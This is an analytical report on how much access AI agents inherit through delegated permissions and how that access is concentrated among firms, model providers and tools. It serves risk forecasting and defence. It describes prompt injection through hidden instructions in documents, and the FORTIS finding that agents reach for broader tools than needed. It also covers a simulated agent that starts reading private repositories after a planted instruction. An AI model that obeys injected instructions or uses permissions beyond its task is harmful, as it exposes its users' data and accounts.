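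The study has a second 4% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. In most applications, only 4% of workers took any action during the 90 days. Those who did used 17% of their permissions. Much of the unused 96% therefore seems to come from people who have an account in an application but never use it.

A salesperson who connects an agent to the customer database probably uses that database already. For such people, the study's unused share is 83%, so an agent that inherits their access holds about six permissions for each one they use. If the agent signs in as the worker everywhere, including applications the worker never opens, the 96% figure is the better guide, and the agent holds 25 permissions for each one the worker uses.

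Oso argues that people rarely misuse excess permissions because they work slowly, exercise judgment and fear losing their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, can carry out hundreds of actions a second, and may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, writes that firms had tolerated excess permissions because cleaning them up wasn't worth it, and he thinks agents change that.

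The argument about exposure is sound, because an agent with a worker's full permissions can do things that the worker never does, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent. But Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), the press release for the study, also claims that agents "will exercise every capability available to them". The study is no evidence for this, because it measured people, not agents. In the simulations by Parkinson and colleagues, agents seldom chose an unnecessarily powerful tool until an ordinary one had failed.

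Oso sells software that limits agents' permissions, and Cyera sells security for AI and data, so both benefit if firms worry about inherited access. Their sample is made up of companies that already pay for security tools. Oso expects the gap to be worse at other companies, which is plausible but untested. The press release also calls the study the first empirical measurement of how enterprise access is used. Given the earlier cloud reports, that could be true only of workplace applications.

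### A worker with 1,000 permissions

Suppose a worker holds 1,000 permissions and has used 40 of them in the past three months. One agent signs in as the worker and inherits all 1,000, while another has its own identity with only the 40 used permissions. By simple count, the first agent has 25 times as much access.

The ratio changes if reading has a weight of 1 and acting a weight of 5, as in the earlier example. If 30 of the worker's 40 permissions are for reading and 10 are for acting, the scoped agent has a weight of 80.

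| The other 960 permissions | Weight of the agent that inherits everything | Ratio to the scoped agent |
|---|---|---|
| All for reading | 1,040 | 13 |
| Half for reading, half for acting | 2,960 | 37 |

A single permission can matter more than all the others. In Salesforce, the customer database that Cyera examined in detail, "Modify All Data" lets its holder change or delete every record. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), firms had given this permission to far more people than intended. If this permission is among the 960, the scoped agent's safety advantage is much larger than either ratio.

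These ratios compare what the two agents could do, not how much damage to expect. A thief with the worker's password could already use all 1,000 permissions. The inheriting agent adds another way to reach them, through an email that misleads the agent or a fault at the agent's provider. The scoped agent limits that new route to 40 permissions, but it will fail at any legitimate task that the worker didn't do in the past three months, such as closing the year's accounts.

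If 1,000 such workers use the same provider, a fault at that provider affects a million permissions when the agents inherit everything and 40,000 when they are scoped. But the provider's share of all delegated access may not change. If every provider's agents inherit everything, each provider holds 25 times as much access as it would with scoped agents, and the HHI stays the same.

Concentration changes when providers grant access differently. Suppose workers are split 60–40 between providers A and B, the same ratio as in the earlier example, and A's agents are scoped while B's inherit everything. For every 100 workers across the two providers, A's agents hold 2,400 permissions and B's hold 40,000. B has 94% of the access, and the HHI rises from 0.52 to 0.89. A forecast of concentration therefore needs to include how each provider usually grants access as well as how many users it has.

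### How agents differ from cloud accounts

A firm can give an agent permissions for one task and withdraw them afterwards, which should make the gap narrower than in the cloud, but cloud developers have had a similar option for years and few use it. Amazon lets them set separate permissions for each function in an application, which is the recommended practice. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, only 7% of applications relied on separate permissions, while 89% used one policy for everything. Applications with separate permissions held 23 on average, and those with a single policy held 739. Narrow permissions evidently work when developers use them, so the cloud record supports a lower forecast, but only for agent products that issue them by default. If only some providers do this, the others' share of total access will rise.

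Agents also explore by trying whatever seems likely to work. *FORTIS* (2026), a set of tests for this behaviour, found three patterns besides the reaction to errors. Models prefer tools that require less information to run. When a request covers several items, they choose a tool with access to everything instead of using a narrow one repeatedly. When a narrow tool lacks an optional feature, they treat that as permission to use a broader one.

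Agents that explore their access are more likely to use spare permissions, which raises the forecast of harm. Exploration also makes the gap between granted and used permissions a worse measure of risk, because the gap shrinks when an agent uses a broad permission unnecessarily, even though the agent is no safer.

The third difference is that software can review agents' permissions more often than people would. D'Antoni and colleagues' program took seconds per role and removed 76% of the allowed actions on average. This lowers the forecast of total access only modestly, because software could already review cloud accounts and the gap between granted and used permissions stayed wide. The effect would be larger if providers removed unused permissions automatically instead of recommending their removal. Even then, past use is a weaker guide to what an agent needs when its next task may differ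 from its last.

Some agents will inherit excess permissions that already exist in the cloud. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), from another security company, found that 18% of organisations had at least one role that Amazon's AI services could assume and that carried serious excess permissions. This figure counts organisations, so it doesn't show how many agents have this access.

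The best starting assumption for the ratio of permissions held to permissions used depends on how an agent gets its access. Some agents sign in as a worker, an arrangement Baron's survey found at 31% of organisations. For these, Oso's figures suggest 6 to 25 permissions held for each one the worker uses. For agents with their own identity, the closest precedent is machine identities in the cloud, which used 3% of their permissions, or about one in 33, in Microsoft's 2024 report. For open-source applications, the medians were nine permissions held and one needed. Nobody has yet published the equivalent ratio for agents, so a forecast should use the whole range and move towards the low end only for products that grant narrow permissions by default.

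## Which firms, providers and tools hold most of the access

Nobody publishes the share of delegated access that each firm, AI provider or tool holds. The closest data are counts of payments by firms, payments and sign-ins to model providers, and GitHub stars for MCP servers. These are proxies for access, and each can be misleading in a different way.

### Firms

Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, searches the records of more than 85,000 customers for payments to AI companies. It counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month. It also compares adopters' monthly AI spending per employee.

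| Firms that pay for AI | July 2026, as first published | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (median) | $7,400 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% (median) | $650 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 |

The July figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and the October figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), the top firms spent more than 600 times as much as a typical company in July. The ratio was about 625 in October, so spending by the top firms and by the typical company rose at about the same rate. However, the "typical company" here already pays for AI, which over 40% of Ramp's customers don't.

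Month-to-month changes among the top 1% are unreliable because the group has fewer than 500 firms and Ramp revises its figures as late transactions arrive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* raised the July figure to $7,976 and reported a 9.7% fall to $7,205 in August. Ramp's dashboard later put August at $8,568, so there may have been no fall.

Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. Even so, no single firm has to dominate. If 480 firms shared that 80% equally, each would account for 0.17% of spending, and together they would add about 0.001 to the HHI. The similarity between these firms matters more for a forecast. Most are technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture-capital backing, so a change in fashion or funding could affect many of them at once.

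A firm's spending on AI agents is a poor guide to how much access they have, partly because a standing permission costs nothing while no agent is using it. An agent that rewrites a large program may cost thousands of dollars to run while working in a single code repository, whereas one that pays suppliers once a week may cost a few dollars and have access to the firm's bank account.

Ramp can now assign some spending to departments, which gives a rough idea of where agents are used. Engineering accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify in October. Customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and agents there are more likely to have access to customer records. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper models, so if that growth continues, the access-weighted total could rise faster than spending.

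The data also suggest that employees start and supervise most of the work. Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Agents working around the clock would have spread token use more evenly across the week.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report from a venture-capital firm, found that agents use 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models that Menlo has invested in. This is compatible with usage that follows the working week, though it seems to contradict it, because agents that employees start on workdays count toward the 80%. Neither figure measures what those agents could do over the weekend with the permissions they keep.

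### Why adoption estimates range from 20% to 90%

Estimates of how many firms use AI at all differ even more than the agent surveys do. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of these estimates.

| Source | Estimate | Who | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, to 3 May 2026 | 19.8% | Representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
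| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | Ramp's US customers | A payment for an AI product that month |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function |

Part of the gap used to come from the wording of the Census question. Until November 2025, the survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). A firm that used a chatbot only for its bookkeeping could reasonably answer no. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp blamed this wording for official estimates that had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years.

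The broader question didn't close the gap. Ramp reported 50.6% for April 2026, about 31 points above the Census estimate for roughly the same time. Ramp's mix of industries can't explain the whole difference, because 33% of its customers pay for AI even in accommodation and food, the lowest of the seven sectors it reports. Its mix of firm sizes can't either, because the rate among its small businesses is 50%. Firms that choose Ramp are probably more interested in new software than others in the same industry. Ramp also counts subscriptions that nobody used that month.

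Ramp's data can also understate AI use. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, notes that they leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. The post's claim that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September is true only of Ramp's customers.

McKinsey's respondents work at much larger organisations, including 36% at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Such a company counts even if only one department is enthusiastic. McKinsey also weights answers by each country's share of world output, so its estimate isn't a count of firms.

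None of these surveys covered which accounts and systems agents could access. The Census figure is the best guide to how many American businesses a failure could affect. McKinsey's figure may be closer to the share of access held by firms that use AI, because large companies grant so much of that access.

### Model providers

OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers was 35.1% in July 2025, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, and 35.8% in October, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Anthropic's share rose from 11.1% to 14.3% over the same months, then grew much faster. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%.

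| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ramp's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 35.1% | 11.1% | Old |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | Old |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | Old |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | Old |
| April 2026 | 39.6% | 38.5% | New, inferred |
| May 2026 | 39.5% | 41.0% | New |
| July 2026 | 39.7% | 43.5% | New |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | New |

Most of OpenAI's apparent sharp recovery after April comes from a change of method. In June, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced better tracking of large contracts. It put OpenAI at 39.5% in May, down 0.1 points from April, and Anthropic at 41%, up 2.5 points. On the new method, the April figures must therefore have been 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic, so OpenAI was still ahead that month and Anthropic passed it in May.

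OpenAI's share of firms rose by 1.1 points between May and October, while Anthropic's rose by 3.8. In August, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. OpenAI gained more in September, but over the whole quarter its share rose by 1.1 points and Anthropic's by 1.4.

Okta's analysis of employee sign-ins at more than 20,000 organisations supports a change of leader in the spring. It found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March and in monthly users in April. Sign-ins are a closer measure of access than payments because they show that someone uses the product, but they don't show whether that person connected it to other accounts or systems.

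Ramp's adoption shares can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), because a business that pays several providers is counted in each provider's share. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that 16% of businesses paid both companies in January 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Those businesses made up about 41% of the firms that paid either company, and by May that share was 52%, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

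Rescaling October's shares to add up to 100% would give an HHI of about 0.43, but that figure would measure the concentration of access only if firms gave the same amount of access to every provider they pay. The calculation would also leave out most of Google's and Microsoft's business customers, who often get AI as part of their office software.

### Shares of spending

Shares of spending do add up to 100%, because each dollar goes to one provider. Menlo Ventures estimates how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces through which software calls a model. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which has the largest share in these estimates.

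| Share of business API spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Others | 12% | 5% |
| HHI | 0.28–0.29 | 0.41 |

By these figures, the effective number of providers fell from about 3.5 to 2.4 in a year. Ramp tracks something similar among customers who use its tool for tracking token costs. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of their token spending, OpenAI 35.1% and Google 1.9%, which gives an HHI of 0.49. Ramp has no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, so its higher figure makes Menlo's somewhat more credible. But Ramp warns that these customers don't represent all the AI spending it sees.

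Four weeks earlier, Anthropic's share in Ramp's data had been 51.3% and OpenAI's 44.2%. Their combined share hardly changed, from 95.5% to 95.6%. One month of data is weak evidence, but it suggests that forecasters can predict the top two companies' combined share more confidently than which company will lead or how large its share will be.

These shares measure spending rather than access. Models with published weights, which anyone can download and run, received 4% of spending in Menlo's data but handled 19% of usage. An agent running on a cheap model can hold the same permissions as one running on an expensive model, so an HHI based on spending will overstate the position of the providers that charge most. API spending also excludes chatbot subscriptions, through which many employees connect their mailboxes.

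### Competing products on the same models

Many competing agent products rely on the same model providers. Cursor, a coding tool, went from $1 million to $2 billion in annual revenue in 26 months, and Ramp's *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI* describes it as built entirely on other companies' models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, Cursor and GitHub Copilot together provide close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The two compete with each other and with Anthropic's Claude Code.

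Suppose five coding agents share a market, and X and Y are the only model providers. X makes agent A, Y makes agent B, and the makers of the other three buy models from X, Y or both.

| Product | Share of access | Through X | Through Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | |
| B | 25% | | 25% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| E | 10% | 10% | |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 0.225 for products and 0.52 for the providers of the models they run on. This is equivalent to 4.4 equally sized products relying on 1.9 equally sized model providers. A customer who switched from product A to product E to avoid depending on provider X would still depend on X.

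The real coding market may look much like this. Menlo estimates that the AI labs' own coding agents took in $24 billion and all other coding products $10 billion. The companies behind those other products probably buy most of their models from the same labs, but no published figures show how they divide each product's requests among the labs. They can change that division within days, and their customers may never find out.

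### Tools

The best-known count of MCP servers measures their popularity. O'Reilly (2025), a technology publisher, published an analysis that ranked 2,874 servers from one online directory by their GitHub stars, which are similar to "likes" on social media. The ten most popular servers had 45.7% of the stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%.

Measured by stars, the tool layer is top-heavy but much less concentrated than the model layer. The HHI of its stars is at least 0.02, and would be only about 0.21 even if one server had all the stars of the top ten.

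Stars do not measure installations or use, which O'Reilly lists as a limit of the analysis. They also favour older projects, since people rarely remove a star. The researchers used only one of several directories and left out some projects that contain more than one server. The count dates from September 2025, so it misses most of the later growth in tools. The UK AI Security Institute's newer download data also show use concentrated in a minority of servers, with companies' official servers receiving 58% of downloads.

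The most popular server, Browser Use, had 61,000 stars, and Playwright, which also operates a web browser, had 18,425. A browser tool can enter any site where its user has logged in, so these two may account for a larger share of the access than of the stars. The most popular servers could both read and make changes in every category except databases and finance, where read-only access was common.

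How much a popular server concentrates risk depends on where it runs. Browser Use can run on the user's own computer, so it doesn't need a central store of tokens that a thief could steal, although a malicious update could reach everyone who installs it. A server hosted by its developer may keep customers' credentials in one place. Activepieces and MindsDB, both in the top ten, each connect an agent to many outside services through one interface. O'Reilly welcomes such gateways because they make it easier to replace one service with another, but they also put several connections behind one piece of software.

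Two other servers in the top ten came from independent developers with no connection to the products the servers control. A user of Framelink, which reads designs from the design program Figma, has to trust its developer as well as Figma.

### What concentrates access

Payment data can miss AI tools that are bundled with other software. Ramp puts Google's share of business customers at 4.5%, but acknowledges that this is probably too low because many firms get Gemini as part of Google Workspace. Okta's records show that Anthropic, the largest of the newer AI companies, had less than half as many business accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth of its monthly users. Most Microsoft 365 users are opening Word or Outlook, not running an agent, but Microsoft can offer all of them an agent that works with the mail and documents it already stores.

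So far, a large user base hasn't guaranteed heavy use of agents. Google's share of API spending fell by more than half in Menlo's data. Ramp also found that cached tokens make up less than half as large a share of usage at Google as at its competitors. Ramp treats these tokens as a sign of agent use because providers create them when they store text that a program sends repeatedly, as agents do at each step.

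Bundling seems strongest in the systems that hold a firm's records. Menlo estimates that established software companies have 91% of the market for AI products in IT and 68% in human resources, while newer AI companies have 96% in coding. Coding brings in far more money, so spending shares favour the AI labs. A measure weighted by access would count payroll and identity systems more heavily and give the established companies a larger share.

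Security reviews may also favour suppliers that a firm already uses. Before an agent can enter the payroll system, the firm has to examine its maker, agree on permissions and set up logging. Most of that work is the same however many tasks the agent will do, so extending an approved agent takes less work than reviewing a new one. Nobody has published a figure for how much work these reviews take, and their effect on concentration is an inference.

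Scale helps the largest providers because they can spread the cost of training and computing over more customers. Menlo found that the leading AI labs received 69% of business spending on using AI in 2026, up from 50% the year before. Defaults also help these providers when customers keep the model or approval setting a product comes with. Some firms now set their own company-wide defaults to save money, but Ramp reports that cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining volume, so these defaults mostly move work to other models from the same two providers.

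### What spreads access

Falling prices make it easier to pay for a second provider. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. But the market leaders made many of the cuts themselves, which gives their customers less reason to leave.

Switching between models is easy. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* covers thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026 through Vercel's gateway, a service that sends requests to many providers. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in a month, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Teams that choose such a gateway presumably want to switch more than most. Much of the switching may also have been between models from the same provider, since 85% of OpenAI's added volume went to its cheapest GPT-5 model.

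Changing providers altogether is slower. Ramp found in January that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their customers a month. At that rate, each would lose roughly 39% within a year, although some customers might return. Ramp concluded that Anthropic was growing mainly by adding customers who kept OpenAI, but in May it reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched from another GenAI vendor". These findings are hard to reconcile unless the May figure includes firms that moved only part of their work or came from vendors other than OpenAI.

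A firm can also replace the model behind an existing agent without moving any access, because the agent product keeps the same access tokens and permissions. Replacing the agent product is harder, since someone has to connect and approve every system again. The ease of switching in Ramp's and Vercel's data may therefore apply much more to model spending than to the products that store the permissions.

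Firms have so far used open-weight models in addition to the leading providers' models, not as replacements. Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models from payments to model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including some closed ones. The share of AI-buying firms that pay for such a platform rose from 4.5% in January to 6.4% in August. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 96.4% of these firms also used OpenAI or Anthropic. Firms that use different models through the same platform also all depend on that platform.

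Firms' use of several AI vendors is well documented but easy to overstate. Okta found that most business customers use more than one AI platform, but it counts Microsoft 365 as one, so a firm with Outlook and ChatGPT would be included. Even when a firm uses two real agent products from different vendors, the second lowers the risk only if it doesn't hold the same permissions as the first.

A new competitor could spread access across more providers. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, reached 6.3% of Ramp's customers in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month and about the share Anthropic had in early 2025. But SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) received only 2.2% of token spending in late October, so most of its new customers were probably still trying it out.

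In Menlo's figures, API spending became more concentrated between 2025 and 2026. Its HHI rose by about 0.12, even though prices fell and models with published weights gained usage. At the tool layer, there is only one count of stars, so it is unknown whether concentration is rising or falling. The direction is also unknown for agent products, where most of the permissions are stored.

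## What could limit or spread the access

Developers can give agents narrower permissions, websites can block them, insurers can refuse to cover agents' mistakes, and regulators can supervise the suppliers that many firms share. These measures affect different parts of a forecast. Total access depends on how many accounts people connect, how much an agent may do in each one, and how long its permission lasts. Concentration depends on how that access is divided among providers, and a measure that reduces total access can make it more concentrated.

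### Permissions for one task

The technology for short-lived, task-specific permissions already exists. An app on GitHub, for example, can obtain a token that expires after an hour and works only in named repositories.

Choosing the right permissions for each task is harder. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that automate the choice. One, MiniScope, selects the permissions that an agent's proposed plan requires, and another matches the meaning of the task to a set of permissions. Cryptographic limits can stop an agent from passing on more access than it received, but they can't correct an original grant that was too broad. An agent's actions may also take effect after the user has withdrawn approval, for example when it has queued an email to send later.

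Few developers seem to choose narrow permissions when broad ones are available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) had more permissions than they needed. In EMA's survey, only a third of firms limited new agents to the permissions their tasks require.

### Putting a price on access

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson et al., October 2026) proposes charging an agent for the access it holds and showing it the price while it plans. The paper includes a short simulation, with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, but reports no experiment.

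The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires, and while it lasts it draws on a budget that refills over time. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price also rises as the session approaches the lethal trifecta of untrusted content, private data and a way to send information out or change things:

cost per minute = (sum of borrowed weights) / (1 − φ)

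φ is the fraction of the three properties that the session already has. If the session has one, the price is 1.5 times the weights, and if it has two, the price is three times the weights. The system refuses any request that would give the session all three. It also adds a surcharge for repeated requests.

In the simulation, a coding agent must fix a failing build after reading public comments, which count as untrusted content. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use 12, because the weights add up to 4 and the session now has two of the three properties. The agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six at 14 units a minute, which includes a surcharge. It uses 93 units in all. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

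Next, the agent encounters a hidden instruction to publish its user's private code. It borrows read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the fixed prohibition on completing the trifecta stops it from publishing anything. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

The budget caps the weight and duration of access, two of the terms in the forecast. In the simulation it holds 600 units and refills by 5 a minute, so a day's borrowing can't exceed 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 units. That is an average weight of about 5.4, less than two write permissions held all day. A standing token that can read and write in all 50 of the user's repositories has a weight of 200, about 37 times that average. The ratio would change with different settings. An agent can also still leak a file within seconds of borrowing access to it.

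Nobody has measured how much delay this scheme would cause or how many tasks would fail. When the budget can't cover a request, the agent has to ask its owner, and in the simulation an unanswered request lapses after 30 minutes. An attacker could use up the budget to block legitimate work. Moving private code into a public repository, which developers sometimes need to do, would require an exception.

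In the earlier simulations with failing tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached but left most tasks unfinished, which hints at the trade-off. Privilege labels improved the largest Qwen model's choices, which suggests that information can help, though that model saw no prices and had no budget.

Per-task permissions could also concentrate access in a new place. In some of the designs that Zhou and Zhang review, an intermediary keeps the user's credentials hidden from the agent. A hijacked agent then has no reusable credential to leak, but someone who breaks into the intermediary may get every user's credentials. If a few identity companies ran these intermediaries for most agents, each agent product would have narrower access, but control over granting access would be more concentrated.

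### Websites that refuse agents

United (2026) announced on 11 November that it was restricting "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants", both on its own platforms and through travel agencies. It cited concerns including shared passwords, unintended purchases and federal rules that require a person to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no explosives. United can still approve agents it trusts, so the word "unauthorized" matters, but CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* leaves it out. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that the airline's new terms require written permission for agents but let search engines index public pages.

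The November reports about eBay rest on weaker evidence of a change. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) had already found a ban on "buy-for-me agents" in the site's instructions to automated visitors in December 2025. The same ban entered eBay's user agreement on 20 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. That update changed the written rules little, since both versions quoted in Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prohibit automated access without eBay's permission, and the new one adds agents as an example.

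In November, a reader told The Verge that Muse, Meta's agent, could no longer compile a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports that The Verge's own tests gave inconsistent results. An eBay spokesperson said the company has no blanket ban and permits AI search and some agent-assisted navigation, but eBay didn't explain why Muse had lost access.

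| Service | Policy on outside agents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks browsing and shopping | Muse blocked September 2026 |
| eBay | Bans orders without human review, allows some search and navigation | In user agreement since February 2026 |
| United | Requires written permission | Announced November 2026 |
| Depop | Restricts agents in its US terms | From January 2027 |
| Target | Allows browsing in some cases | Reported November 2026 |
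| Shopify | Opens a catalogue of a billion listings to shoppers' agents | Reported November 2026 |

The Depop entry comes from Morton (2026), *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*. The entries for Amazon, Target and Shopify come mostly from Apetrei.

Before it blocked Muse, Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, but a federal appeals court lifted it on 4 August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according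 to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Later that month, Amazon barred Muse, calling it a safety risk (Fielding, 2026, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). Meta had refused to keep the agent off the site (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). According to Manic (2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*), Amazon relied on its conditions of use. The ruling had weakened the hacking claim, and a site's standard instructions to automated visitors can single out only programs that identify themselves by name. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot (*Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*).

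Some companies block agents from their systems, but so far mainly in shopping and travel. Early users of Perplexity's Comet made 3% of their agentic queries on Amazon and 11% on email services. Google and Microsoft, which run the largest of those email services, sell their own assistants and have less reason to block agents.

Blocking agents may also push people to give them broader access. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses a site through the agent. That gives AI companies a legal reason to run agents in the user's browser, where sites may also find them harder to recognise. A shopper who switches from a store's connector to a browser agent gives it access to every account signed in in that browser. United's announcement described no narrower alternative, such as a token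 for changing seats, so a customer who ignores the ban has to share a password or a logged-in session.

The number of people who respond this way is unknown. In the only documented workaround, Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. Forecasters should therefore lower their estimates of how many accounts agents can enter by less than the number of blocked sites suggests, and allow for some growth in browser access.

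Selective blocking could also raise concentration. eBay says it is in talks with potential partners, and a large AI company can offer a store more customers than a small one. If ten agents have equal shares of a store's agent traffic and the store then blocks all but two, which split the traffic equally, the HHI for access to that store rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Fees could have a similar effect. When JPMorgan told data aggregators it would charge them, the big ones signed contracts, but a new agent company would have less bargaining power.

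### Insurers' exclusions

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one provider's mistake.

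An insurance exclusion makes a firm bear the excluded losses itself, which should make it more careful about granting permissions. However, general liability insurance mainly covers harm to other people, such as injury, property damage and defamation. A payment that an agent sends to a thief would more often fall under crime or cyber insurance, so the Verisk wording may not affect the riskiest permissions. There are no public data on how many policies carry these exclusions or whether any firm has restricted its agents because of them, so their effect on a forecast is a guess for now.

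Some insurers sell AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay out if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Insurers could require policyholders to give agents only the access their tasks need, a rule known as least privilege. They could also find it cheaper to assess a few widely used products than hundreds of small ones, which would steer customers towards the largest providers.

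### Financial regulators and shared suppliers

Banks and insurers are among the few businesses whose regulators already supervise shared technology suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let the three European financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical if the financial system depends on it heavily and would struggle to replace it. Overseers can then inspect the supplier and issue recommendations, and can impose daily penalties if it refuses to cooperate. As a last resort, national authorities can require financial firms to stop using the supplier.

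The EU's first list of suppliers to be supervised under DORA, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the EU supervised AI only as part of what a larger technology company supplied. A bank that used Claude through Amazon's cloud had a supervised supplier, but a bank that bought the same model directly from Anthropic did not. DORA still required both banks to manage the risk.

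Similar rules took effect in Britain in January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later the Treasury had designated none, and a House of Commons committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

In December 2025, the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, published a report on AI. It lists supplier concentration and many firms' use of similar models among the features of AI that could amplify a crisis. Its non-binding recommendations to policymakers include changes to capital and liquidity requirements and rules that would make AI providers and users bear more of the risk they create.

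None of these rules limits a provider's market share. They mainly affect how long a failure lasts and how quickly firms can switch, because DORA requires banks to plan an exit from suppliers that support important functions. DORA could also improve the data behind a forecast, since it requires financial firms to give supervisors a register of their technology contracts and the functions each one supports. The registers don't list agents' permissions, but they come closer to measuring dependence on each provider than payment data do.

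Compliance costs could increase concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week of the EU's privacy law taking effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. AI supervision might have a similar effect if banks responded by buying all their models through a designated cloud company, which already has the staff to deal with inspectors. A 17% increase would raise the HHI for Menlo's 2026 spending shares from 0.41 to 0.48. This only illustrates the size of such an increase, because website vendors and AI providers are very different markets.

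### Permissions as a lever against loss of control

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, makes a broader proposal for managing AI systems' access to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Researchers disagree about which abilities would make a system dangerous in this way, and at what level, so the playbook concentrates on conditions that people can already change.

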